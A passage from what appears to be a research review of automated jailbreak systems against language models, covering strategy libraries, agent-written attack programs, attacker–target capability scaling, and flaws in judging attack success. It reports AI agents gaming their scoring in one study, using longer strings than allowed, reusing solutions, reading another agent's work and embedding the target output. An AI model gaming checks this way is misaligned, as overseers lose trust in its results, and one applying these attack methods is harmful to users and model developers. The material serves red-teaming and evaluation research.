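Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies with Llama-2-7B and then used it, unchanged, with seven attackers against seven targets. With Llama-2-7B as the attacker, attacks succeeded on 27.5% of requests to Llama-2-7B itself, 41.3% to Llama-3-70B and 48.0% to Gemini Pro. A stronger attacker, Llama-3-70B, did better with the same library, succeeding on 64.4% of requests to Gemini Pro. They did not run the same tests with an empty library, so the results show that the library can be used with other attackers and targets, but not how much it contributed to the success rates.

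In a second round, AutoDAN-Turbo could add to its library as it attacked, which raised success by less than 5 points in every pairing. When Llama-2-7B was the attacker, the library stayed at 21 strategies whichever of the seven models it attacked. With the six other attackers, the library grew to between 23 and 35. Changing the attacker produced new entries but changing the target did not, which suggests that AutoDAN-Turbo mostly draws out knowledge already in its attacker model.

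### What the library costs

With a finished library, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 6.7 queries for each success, compared with 53 for PAIR and 52 for TAP. Building the library takes many more queries. Liu and colleagues report that during the learning stage, the success rate against Gemini Pro was 19.6% after 4,000 queries (ten for each request), 50.3% after 10,000 and 66.3% after 50,000. If a library takes 50,000 queries to build and saves about 46 on each success, it makes up for those queries after roughly 1,100 successes. A company that tests many models could reach that number, but someone with a handful of requests would need fewer queries with PAIR.

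In the same experiment, PAIR and TAP stopped improving after about 25 queries per request, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that only a system with memory benefits from more queries. The figures don't quite support this, because TAP leveled off at 38.8% on Gemini Pro in this experiment but reached 57.4% on the same model in the main test, so it evidently could improve further.

Running several models at once also takes a lot of hardware. Llama-3-70B alone needs about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory, and Liu and colleagues recommend four data-centre processors for it.

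### What seven human strategies added

Liu and colleagues then added seven jailbreak strategies from academic papers to the library, either at the start, while it was empty, or after the system had gone 3,000 attempts without finding anything new. With Llama-3-70B as the attacker, the success rate against GPT-4-1106-turbo rose from 88.5% to 90.2% with early insertion and to 93.4% with late insertion. Against Llama-2-7B, it rose from 34.3% to 36.3% and 39.4%, respectively.

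The late insertion is more informative because the system had by then stopped finding strategies, yet adding seven ideas from the literature raised its success rate again. AutoDAN-Turbo had therefore missed useful strategies that people already knew. Several of the seven hide the request in a cipher, in pictures made of text characters or in a mixture of languages. Many of the self-found strategies that Liu and colleagues print are forms of persuasion, so the attacker seems to have explored persuasion thoroughly and some other kinds of strategy hardly at all.

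The human strategies also helped the attacker discover new ones. Against GPT-4-1106-turbo, late insertion increased the library from 56 entries to 70, which includes the seven human strategies and seven more that the attacker found. Early insertion increased it only to 63, and the human strategies account for that whole increase. Liu and colleagues explain that with late insertion the attacker had a full library of strategies to combine with the new ones.

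The results with Gemma-7B as the attacker are less reliable. Inserting human strategies late appears to raise its success rate against GPT-4-1106-turbo from 73.8% to 81.9%, but in the main results the same attacker reaches 83.8% against the same target without any human strategies.

### AutoRedTeamer

The system in *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reads research papers to find strategies for its library. It starts with four attacks: PAIR, a disguise that uses ASCII art, a set of human-written templates, and a template by a well-known expert jailbreaker.

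An agent then searches an academic database for jailbreak papers from the past year. It rates each paper on how novel the method is, how much it differs from the attacks in the library and how successful it was reported to be. For promising papers, the agent writes a program that carries out the attack and tests it on a few HarmBench requests. If the attack succeeds on fewer than 30% of them, the agent revises the program. It may also combine principles from several papers into a new attack.

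The main text reports eight attacks added in this way, but an appendix lists thirteen. Most are familiar, such as role-play and appeals to authority. Zhou and colleagues present only two as new ideas from the language model, one based on puzzles and one on cultural references.

A second agent carries out the attacks. Its memory holds past test cases, the attacks used on them, and the success rate and cost of each attack and combination of attacks. AutoRedTeamer searches this memory for a similar request, rather than for a similar reply from the target as AutoDAN-Turbo does.

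Zhou and colleagues compared the systems on 240 HarmBench requests.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | AutoRedTeamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 60% | 60% | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 66% | 76% | 69% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 81% | 88% | 96% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 5% | 2% | 28% |

AutoRedTeamer's clearest lead was on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the expert's template alone had a 14% success rate there, half of AutoRedTeamer's and several times that of any other automated method. On Llama-3.1-70B, Zhou and colleagues separately tested the best combinations from the system's memory. The most successful one joined two of the four human-made attacks and had an 83% success rate, about the same as the full system. On that model, the system's main achievement was finding a good pair among attacks that people had supplied.

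The same study tested the agent without its memory of which attacks had worked before. On GPT-4o, success fell from 69% to 43%, and the agent needed 24 calls per request instead of 16. Choosing attacks at random lowered success to 12%, so the agent's judgement about which attack suited a request helped considerably even without memory.

Zhou and colleagues report that building AutoRedTeamer's library took 82 calls, compared with 60,000 for AutoDAN-Turbo's. The gap is mostly because AutoDAN-Turbo finds its strategies by trial and error, while AutoRedTeamer takes most of its strategies from researchers who had already tested them and written up what worked. The 82 calls include checking the attacks but not the work of finding them.

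In another of the study's experiments, the success rate on Llama-3.1-70B was 78% with only the attacks the agent had added, slightly above the 75% with only the four human attacks. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent can discover effective strategies independently. But since most of the added attacks came from the literature, the result mainly shows that the agent can turn a paper into a working program.

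### JailbreakSkill

*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores strategies as skills, a format developers use to give AI agents new abilities. A skill is a small folder containing written instructions on what a method does and when to use it, and sometimes a program. An agent can use, replace or revise each skill separately.

The system starts with 16 skills that Wen and colleagues distilled from papers, code repositories and websites. Some encode or disguise the words of a request, some present it as a piece of code or a table to complete, and others place it in a story, a role or a professional setting. Eleven use a language model to rewrite the request, and the other five insert it into a fixed template.

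In the first stage, the system tries up to ten skills on each request. It chooses the order from its record of what has worked on requests in the same risk category. Skills with no record there go first, and the rest follow in order of this value:

average score + 0.45 × √(log *N* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the system has tried the skill in that category, and *N* is the total for all skills. The second term gives a larger bonus to skills with fewer tries, since their averages may be misleading. When *N* is 100, a skill tried 25 times gets a bonus of 0.19 and a skill tried four times gets 0.48.

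Wen and colleagues tested this stage on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used HarmBench and AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful instructions, and counted an attack as successful only if the reply received the judge's highest score. Average success was 72.0% on AdvBench and 68.1% on HarmBench. When the system tried its skills in random order, the averages were 63.9% and 60.7%. Memory therefore added about 8 points, and most of the success came from the human strategies.

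The skills are useful partly because they work on different requests. Using only the best skill for each model and benchmark, chosen with hindsight, would solve 54.0% of cases, while all 16 skills together solve 72.6%. The skill with the highest average success rate never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AdvBench.

In the second stage, an agent groups the unsolved requests by risk category and looks for a common cause of failure, such as the target recognising the harmful intent, the rewriting losing the original request, or the prompt giving too little context. The agent then refines one skill, combines two or writes a new one. The system keeps the resulting skill if it solves at least one request that all earlier attempts had failed to solve. This is a low bar, because a weak skill will sometimes succeed by luck if it gets enough tries.

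After revision, average success across five models rose by 17.5 points on AdvBench and 13.4 on HarmBench. But the attacker had 10 attempts at each request before revision and up to 30 afterwards. Wen and colleagues also tested the rival methods with 10 and then 30 attempts, which shows the effect of extra attempts alone. The averages below come from their results for the same five models. ReNeLLM is an earlier method that rewrites a request and nests it in a scenario.

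| Method | AdvBench: 10 / 30 attempts | Gain in points | HarmBench: 10 / 30 attempts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 33.2% / 46.5% | 13.3 | 33.2% / 43.5% | 10.3 |
| TAP | 62.8% / 75.1% | 12.3 | 39.8% / 51.1% | 11.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 41.1% / 57.5% | 16.4 | 45.7% / 63.5% | 17.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.5% / 52.5% | 26.0 | 17.9% / 39.7% | 21.8 |
| JailbreakSkill | 56.7% / 74.2% | 17.5 | 54.5% / 67.9% | 13.4 |

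JailbreakSkill's gains are about as large as those other methods got from 20 more attempts. The comparison is a little unfair to JailbreakSkill, which started from a higher level on most of these measures and had only the harder requests left. Even so, the averages alone don't show that revising the skills worked better than continuing to try.

The results for GPT-5.4 are more convincing. On AdvBench, JailbreakSkill's success rate against this model rose from 13.9% to 62.5%, while no other method gained more than about 16 points. This increase accounts for more than half of JailbreakSkill's average gain on the benchmark. On the other four models, JailbreakSkill gained about 10 points on average, less than TAP did.

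AutoDAN-Turbo finished well behind TAP on both benchmarks in this comparison, although Liu and colleagues had found the opposite on older models. Its performance depends heavily on the library it has at the start of a test, and giving each attacker the same number of attempts per request doesn't control for that.

### Revised skills on unseen requests and models

Wen and colleagues also tested seven of the revised skills on requests that had not been used to produce them. They chose the seven that had solved the most requests during revision, without looking at how well the skills transferred. They tried each skill once on each request, sending the same prompt to the model on which the skill was developed and to two others.

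| Requests | Original model | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen requests from the same benchmark | 36.2% | 40.6% | 25.6% |
| 55 requests from JailbreakBench | 29.1% | 35.3% | 20.3% |

The skills work beyond the cases used to develop them. Two skills developed on GPT-5.4 succeeded against it on 38% and 49% of JailbreakBench requests with one attempt per request. With ten attempts per request, the starting skills had succeeded on only 14% of AdvBench and 27% of HarmBench against the same model. The requests differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the skills improved.

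The high success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is less informative, because the starting skills had already succeeded on about 98% of the requests in both benchmarks. GLM 5.2 is a harder test, and the skills' success rates on it varied widely. One skill succeeded on 71% of the JailbreakBench requests, while two others failed on all of them. One skill had a 3% success rate on GLM 5.2 for AdvBench requests, but most of the replies still contained specific harmful information and fell just short of the judge's top score.

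### How much human material each system starts with

| System | Attack methods at the start | Source of new entries |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | None | The attacker's own attempts |
| AutoRedTeamer | 4 | Research papers, and combinations of ideas from them |
| JailbreakSkill | 16 | Revisions prompted by failed attacks |

Other systems from 2026 also build on existing attacks. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) describes an agent with seven jailbreak tools, six of them from earlier work, and a written guide that summarises how well each has performed. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) addresses the problem of old entries that stop working and clutter the library. Its system reuses entries that still succeed, modifies entries to fit similar new cases, creates new ones when the search stalls, and retires those whose success declines. The agent in *AutoRISE* goes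 beyond maintaining a library and rewrites its own attack program.

AutoDAN-Turbo is the only one of the three systems in the table that begins with no attacks, but it still draws on human ideas. The instructions for its summariser list 40 persuasion techniques from people's earlier work on persuasion, such as flattery and time pressure, and suggest using these names wherever they fit. The summariser doesn't write the attacks, but the attacker later receives its names and definitions as guidance, so the list can affect which attacks are tried as well as how they are labelled. The attacker is also instructed to use persuasion, which may help explain why it found so few technical disguises.

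The other two systems are given more to start with, so they provide less evidence about discovery. Even after revision, JailbreakSkill's skills can stay close to the originals. Wen and colleagues give completing an unfinished document as an example of a novel strategy, but the starting library already included completing code and tables.

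## Experiments with reasoning models and coding agents as attackers

Most of the experiments described so far changed the loop around the attacker by adding a tree, a library or better instructions. The attacker model matters too, as the PAIR experiments showed, and much better models have since become available. Later experiments help separate the effect of the loop from the effect of the model. Some remove most of the loop, some run the same loop with many attacker models, and some let a coding agent redesign the loop.

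### Reasoning models with little machinery around them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested whether such models could jailbreak other models with almost no scaffolding. Each attacker received one set of instructions, which included a harmful goal, and then talked to the target for ten turns. It had no search tree or strategy library, and no judge scored its progress. Unlike PAIR's target, the target had the whole conversation in its context, so the attacker could lead up to its request gradually.

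Four attackers pursued 70 goals against nine targets, and the targets produced 25,200 replies. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

The study's overall success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 goals had at least one top-scoring reply. Each goal was tested with 36 pairings of attacker and target, and each pairing produced ten replies, so every goal had 360 chances to succeed. A single attacker facing a single target would succeed far less often. Even in cybercrime, the most successful category, only 7.9% of replies got the top score, although many early turns were deliberately harmless.

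| Attacker | Goals with a top-scoring reply from at least one target | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 0.55 |

The targets' vulnerability varied just as widely. Combined, the four attackers achieved 90% of the goals against DeepSeek-V3 and 61% against GPT-4o, but only 3% (two goals) against Claude 4 Sonnet.

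To test whether reasoning was responsible, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, for ten of the goals. Only four of its targets' 900 replies reached the top score. The researchers conclude that reasoning is essential, but Qwen3 is also a reasoning model, and its average harm score was lower than DeepSeek-V3's 0.89. An attacker's results also depend on its willingness to attack. Qwen3 often told the target what tactics it was about to use, or stopped playing its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue once it detected that it had succeeded, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

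The attackers relied heavily on their instructions, which explained how to spread an attack over several turns, how to respond to refusals and which persuasion strategies to try. The researchers had refined these instructions through extensive pretesting, and an attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target didn't appear able to succeed. The attackers used flattery or rapport-building in 85% of cases and an educational or research framing in 69%, and most of their strategies matched the ones suggested to them. So this experiment used human-written advice and a model capable of following it in place of the loop's components.

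### The capability gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, kept the attack loops fixed and varied the models. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, from 22 attackers and 29 targets, on 50 HarmBench requests with up to 25 attempts each. They used four attacks: PAIR, TAP, PAP (which rewrites requests using human persuasion techniques) and Crescendo (which escalates over several turns).

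Safety training can make a capable model a poor attacker, so the researchers first fine-tuned every attacker to stop refusing. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to psychology. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score.

More capable targets were harder to jailbreak. Google had found the opposite, but it had tested prompt injection on only two Gemini models. In the larger study, attack success fell gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, then quickly once the target's score was higher.

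Panfilov and colleagues describe this pattern with log-odds, which turn a proportion *p* into log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The capability gap, *δ*, is the log-odds of the attacker's exam score minus those of the target's. Taking the most successful of the four attacks for each pair, their median curve is:

log-odds of success = 1.73*δ* − 0.79

By this formula, an attacker that scores 60% on the exam should succeed on about 65% of requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that scores 60%, and 8% against one that scores 80%. A curve fitted only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family closely predicted the results for OpenAI's and Google's closed reasoning models. Four early Llama models resisted attack much better than their scores predicted, probably because of how Meta trained them. Llama 2, for example, was known for refusing even harmless requests.

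The design of the loop still mattered. With the same number of queries, PAIR and TAP outperformed PAP and Crescendo overall, though PAP and Crescendo did better on the more robust targets. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's success in its original tests to the use of GPT-4 as the attacker. Comparisons of attack methods can be misleading if the methods use different attacker models.

When Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with the same attacker and different judges, success over 25 attempts stayed nearly constant. TAP's success had collapsed with GPT-3.5 as its evaluator, but in that experiment a false report of success ended the search. Panfilov and colleagues instead let the attacker finish, then used a separate judge to check every reply. A better judge did help pick the single best prompt, which an attacker would need to do without that final check.

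They also used the curve to forecast the success of human red teamers, whom they treated as an attacker scoring 89.8% on the exam. The formula gives this attacker a 64% success rate against a target scoring 80%, 30% against one scoring 90%, and 11% against one scoring 95%. This forecast is speculative because it assumes that people jailbreak about as well as a language model with the same exam score. People also remember what worked and reuse it on other requests, which none of the four attacks does. In addition, a difference of a few exam questions can change the prediction considerably near the top of the scale.

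It isn't clear which abilities make a good attacker. In this study, success correlated most strongly with scores on the exam's social science sections, which might reflect skill at persuasion. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compared newer models as prompt injection attackers, giving them all the same frozen database of strategies. The better attackers also tended to be better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Capable models do well on most tests, so neither correlation can show which skill is responsible.

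### Letting a coding agent rewrite the attack program

The systems described so far change prompts or descriptions of strategies, but not the program that runs the attack. *AutoRISE*, from Microsoft, lets a coding agent change that program too.

In the earlier example of a chatbot guarding the password "marigold", PAIR would reword its riddle about flowers. AutoDAN-Turbo might add "guessing games" to its library and try one on another chatbot. A coding agent could write a program that plays several kinds of game, records what each reply reveals and uses that record to choose the next game. Such a program can make decisions that are hard to express in a prompt or a description.

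AutoRISE's agent is Claude Code, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. In each cycle it reads the previous results, forms a hypothesis about them and edits the attack program. A separate program, which the agent can't change, then runs the attack for five minutes and computes a score:

*S* = 0.6*r* + 0.1(*d* + *n* + *c* + *t*)

Here *r* is the share of attempts that at least two of three judge models count as successful, *d* measures how much the prompts differ from one another in meaning, and *n* is the share of prompts that differ enough from those of the previous three cycles. The last two terms, *c* and *t*, are the shares of harm categories and targets in which the attack has had some success. The agent keeps its edit if the score rises and otherwise restores the old program. *AutoRISE* calls *n* "novelty", but a prompt can count toward it even if it uses a strategy that people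 have known for years.

To measure the value of this freedom, the researchers ran three versions of the system against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles. All three versions used the same agent and started with the same nine techniques.

| What the agent could change | Best success rate | Average success, last 13 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | 55% | 46% |
| Settings and strategy descriptions | 83% | 64% |
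| The whole program | 85% | 79% |

The agent was the same in every version, so these differences come from the design of the loop. Full freedom raised the average by 15 points over strategy descriptions alone, but it raised the best cycle by only two. The agent that could only add descriptions wrote seven new ones, and each helped for a cycle or two before its prompts began to resemble earlier ones. The unrestricted agent wrote eight procedures that merged existing techniques, and chose among them based on the type of request. *AutoRISE* reports only one run of each version on one target, so chance may account for some of the difference. The middle version also lacks AutoDAN-Turbo's method for looking up strategies, so the result doesn't show that rewriting the program beats a complete library system.

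The researchers then ran the unrestricted agent twice more, with longer instructions that included a list of strategy ideas. One run attacked four moderately protected models, and the other attacked GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which are better protected. From each run they selected 200 successful prompts and compared them with eight existing prompt sets. The table shows results for the five models that neither run attacked. JBDistill-Bench, the strongest existing set on average, is a selection of the best prompts from earlier attacks.

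| Target | JBDistill-Bench | AutoDAN-Turbo prompts | AutoRISE, standard run | AutoRISE, frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.0% | 25.0% | 88.0% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41.6% | 16.0% | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24.6% | 13.0% | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | 10.6% | 14.0% | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Average | 23.0% | 13.6% | 40.0% | 35.7% |

Much of the standard set's 17-point lead comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller relative of one of the models used in that run. Without it, the lead is 8.5 points. The frontier set transferred more evenly, perhaps because the agent couldn't rely on weaknesses specific to one model family.

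These figures compare collections of prompts rather than attackers. Four of the eight existing sets consist of plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, and AutoDAN-Turbo couldn't adapt to the targets as it normally would. AutoRISE also chooses what to ask for within each harm category, so its requests may be easier to satisfy than those in the other sets. AutoRISE prompts that had worked on GPT-5.4 worked again only about 29% of the time.

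Much of the success came from familiar strategies. In the standard run, three of the nine starting techniques produced 90% of the jailbreaks. Those techniques almost never worked in the frontier run, where a kind of cipher and long series of examples together produced 97% of the jailbreaks. *AutoRISE* presents these two strategies as the agent's inventions, but the starting techniques already included simpler forms of both, and Panfilov and colleagues had cited publications on each in 2025. Even if the agent didn't originate these ideas, it found and combined them cheaply, since the two runs cost $116 in total.

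### Agents that develop attack algorithms

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to improve on GCG, the gradient search. The agents wrote search algorithms, which then produced the attack strings. Like GCG, these algorithms need the target model's weights.

An agent began with 33 published methods and their results. It proposed a new method, programmed it, tested it and used the outcome to plan the next one. Every method had to produce a string of the same length and had the same computing budget, measured in arithmetic operations, so none could win just by running longer. The researchers then tested the new methods on material the agent hadn't seen.

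In one experiment in *Claudini*, Claude Opus 4.6 developed attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. Claude developed the attacks using a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method succeeded on 47.5% of these. Two independent runs by Claude produced quite different algorithms, which succeeded on 75% and 80%. The paper reports the version from each run that did best on these test requests, so the figures are probably a little high.

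In a second experiment, the agent developed algorithms to find strings that made small open models output random sequences of tokens. It never saw a harmful request. The researchers then used its algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist such attacks. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning. The agent had not worked with this model or this task, so it had found a better general search method.

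On the same loss measure as GCG, where lower is better, Claude's best method averaged 1.85 on unseen random sequences across five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned human method. On Llama-2-7B, however, which the agent had used during development, the method's loss was 4.49, worse than the original GCG's 4.15.

*Claudini* also compared four agents on Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Agent | Loss during development | Loss on unseen sequences |
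|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| A published method after tuning | 1.70 | 2.45 |

The four agents' results differed greatly, even though all four had the same published methods to build on. GLM-5.1 did worse than ordinary automatic tuning. The models ran in different coding tools, which may account for some of the differences.

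### What happens when the agent has less human work to build on

The researchers repeated the experiment with two of the agents, supplying only GCG instead of all 33 methods. Claude's best loss during development rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Restricting Claude to GCG therefore raised the loss more than replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 and keeping all 33 methods. With only GCG, even Claude did worse than a tuned version of the best human methods.

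This experiment probably understates the importance of earlier work, because both agents still had internet access. Claude found another published method online and downloaded a small model to use with it. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings and made little progress. A ready-made collection helped both agents even though much of the same literature was available online.

*Claudini* traced how the algorithms developed and found that most progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. New ideas were rare and mainly concerned how to continue when a search got stuck. The researchers suspect that their set-up may have discouraged originality, because the agent could only test complete algorithms, whereas a human researcher would also investigate half-formed ideas and unexpected failures.

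### Delegating research that a program can score

Combining and tuning methods, as these agents do, is a normal part of research that people often neglect. Automatic tuning alone cut the average loss of one published method from 3.43 to 2.51. *Claudini* recommends that researchers compare any new attack with older attacks tuned in this way, and that developers call a defence robust only after it has withstood an agent's attempts to break it. Both suggestions seem reasonable now that an agent can test a hundred variations without a person choosing each one.

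People still have to watch what the agent is optimising. Late in one run against the safeguard model, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring. It used longer strings than the rules allowed, searched for random starting points that happened to score well and reused earlier solutions. These changes greatly reduced the loss during development but didn't help on unseen requests. In another run, GPT-5.5 noticed a Claude agent using the same processors, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

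A held-out test doesn't catch every shortcut. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that its string could include the sequence the target was supposed to produce. This worked equally well on unseen sequences, where its loss of 0.04 was the lowest of any agent's. The method's weakness showed only in the prompt injection test, where it did worse than the tuned human methods. An agent's method therefore needs testing on a different task as well as on new examples of the same one.

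*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) builds some of this supervision into the loop. Its system looks for weaknesses in AI agents such as Claude Code, and must state each proposed weakness as a claim that an experiment could disprove. Every ten rounds, a separate critic agent checks whether the system has exploited the scoring or left areas unsearched.

Research is also harder to delegate to agents when the starting material is messy. *Claudini* cites an earlier benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, in which agents tried to break 75 defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give the wrong answer. The best agents broke 75% of the defences written as hacking-competition exercises, but 21% of those from real research. *Claudini*'s agents had a much easier start because people had already rewritten 33 methods to run in one program with the same scoring.

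## How success and diversity are measured, and how the measures fail

An attack success rate depends on choices researchers make before the attack begins: the requests, the number of attempts, the version of the target, the judge, and how harmful a reply must be to count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are worth comparing only if both accurately estimate the same quantity. Many published comparisons use rates that estimate different quantities or estimate them inaccurately.

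### Why two success rates are rarely comparable

The number of attempts can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of attack does. In one published test on Llama-2-13B, GCG had a success rate of 31% and Generation Exploitation had 89%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that GCG got one reply per request, while Generation Exploitation could use the best of 392. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%.

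Repetition alone can rival an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B each of the 160 plain questions from *JailbreakRadar* 50 times, at a setting that makes replies unusually random, and got at least one success on 83% of the questions. In *JailbreakRadar*, the best of 17 attacks reached 88% on that model, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies' judges weren't identical, but anyone who reports the best of many attempts should show that the attack works better than repeating the plain question.

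Researchers also calculate success rates using different denominators, such as messages sent or challenges attempted. In the security challenge logs that Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analysed in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), 2% of messages succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried.

The requests, the target and the threshold for harm also vary between studies. Of the ten questions about political activities in *JailbreakRadar*, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. The target can change even when the model's name stays the same. An update to ChatGPT, for example, weakened most of Shen and colleagues' templates. Thresholds for harm range from Franco's four-of-five vote to GCG's check that a response contains none of a list of refusal phrases.

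Small tests add random error to measured success rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) builds on earlier warnings that such tests produce wide confidence intervals and unreliable comparisons. An attack that succeeds on 50 of 100 requests could have a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%, and one that fails on all 100 could still have a true rate of 3%.

### Six judges against three people

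To choose a judge for PAIR, Chao and colleagues collected 100 prompts with their replies, about half of them jailbreaks. Three expert annotators labelled each pair, with 95% agreement. The researchers then compared six automated judges with the annotators' majority vote. In the table, false positives are the share of harmless replies that a judge classified as jailbreaks, and false negatives are the share of real jailbreaks that it missed.

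| Judge | Agreement with people | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 detection contest | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| GCG's list of refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Small BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

GPT-4 agreed with people most often about whether a jailbreak had succeeded, but Chao and colleagues thought it worse to report a false success than to miss a real one. They therefore chose Llama Guard, although it missed nearly half of the real jailbreaks.

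A judge's errors distort the reported rate in a predictable way. If *t* is the true success rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *m* the false-negative rate, the judge will on average report:

(1 − *m*)*t* + *f*(1 − *t*)

Suppose an attack succeeds on 5% of requests and GPT-4 judges one reply to each. It correctly flags 93% of the successes, or 4.65% of all requests, and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, or 15.2% of all requests. The reported success rate is therefore about 20%, four times the true rate, and fewer than a quarter of the reported successes are real. At a true rate of 50%, the reported rate would be about 54%. False positives therefore inflate the reported rate most on well-defended models, where nearly every reply is harmless.

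This calculation assumes that GPT-4 makes errors as often on the new replies as it did on Chao and colleagues' sample. That sample had only about 50 harmless replies, so the 16% error rate is based on roughly eight mistakes, and the underlying rate could plausibly be from 8% to 29%.

A judge's error rates also differ from one target model to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that an attack truly breaks half the time. The judge classifies about 80% of each model's replies correctly, but it leans towards false positives on one, where it reports a 60% success rate, and towards false negatives on the other, where it reports 46%. Similarly, two common judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's safe replies as harmful because of their distinctive style.

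### How errors build up over many attempts

PAIR may make up to 90 attempts at a request, and each harmless reply gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If every reply is harmless and Llama Guard wrongly flags each with a probability of 7%, the chance of at least one false success is:

1 − 0.93^90 = 0.9985

A false success is then almost certain if the judge's errors are independent from one reply to the next, but PAIR's results show that this assumption can be far too pessimistic. With Llama Guard as judge, PAIR recorded no successes on 100 requests to Claude 2.1. Plain refusals are easy to judge, so errors presumably cluster on vague, evasive or garbled replies. Still, an independent error rate of 1% would produce a false success on 60% of requests.

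Stopping at the first "success" makes the problem worse. If the judge misses a real jailbreak, the attacker tries again and may soon get another, but if the judge accepts a useless reply, the run ends and the reply is counted as a success. The search therefore ends at either a real jailbreak or a reply that the judge wrongly accepts, and on a well-defended target the wrongly accepted reply may come first. An attacker that receives the scores can also drift towards prompts whose replies the judge overrates. This may partly explain why Franco's judges rejected most of the successes that PAIR's scorer had reported.

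### Later evidence on judges

Newer judges haven't solved the problem. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) ran attacks on a small open model with three judge models, each of which gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reply complied with the request. PAIR's success rate was 8% with one judge, 68% with another and 84% with the third. The rate for an improved version of GCG ranged from 6% to 88%. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the gaps include the judge's effect on the search as well as differences in scoring. All three judges were small, and larger ones might agree more.

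Davis and colleagues propose a different test. One model reads only the reply and writes the request that its content would answer. Another writes five decoys, which are requests that resemble the original but ask for something different. A model then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and picks the one that matches the original, or neither. The reply counts as a jailbreak if the reconstruction is picked in most of the comparisons. The test narrowed PAIR's range to between 64% and 86%. It almost never counted a refusal as a jailbreak, but it missed many real jailbreaks whose replies contained too little information to reconstruct the request.

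*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels of replies from four open models under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four safety judges did only slightly better than chance. Another automated judge had already flagged every reply as harmful, so the plain refusals that judges handle well were mostly absent. The result therefore shows how poorly the judges separate real successes from false ones among flagged replies, but not how accurate they are on all replies.

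The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, with random changes to the characters. In one comparison it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. Adding more judges helped less, because they were sometimes unanimously wrong.

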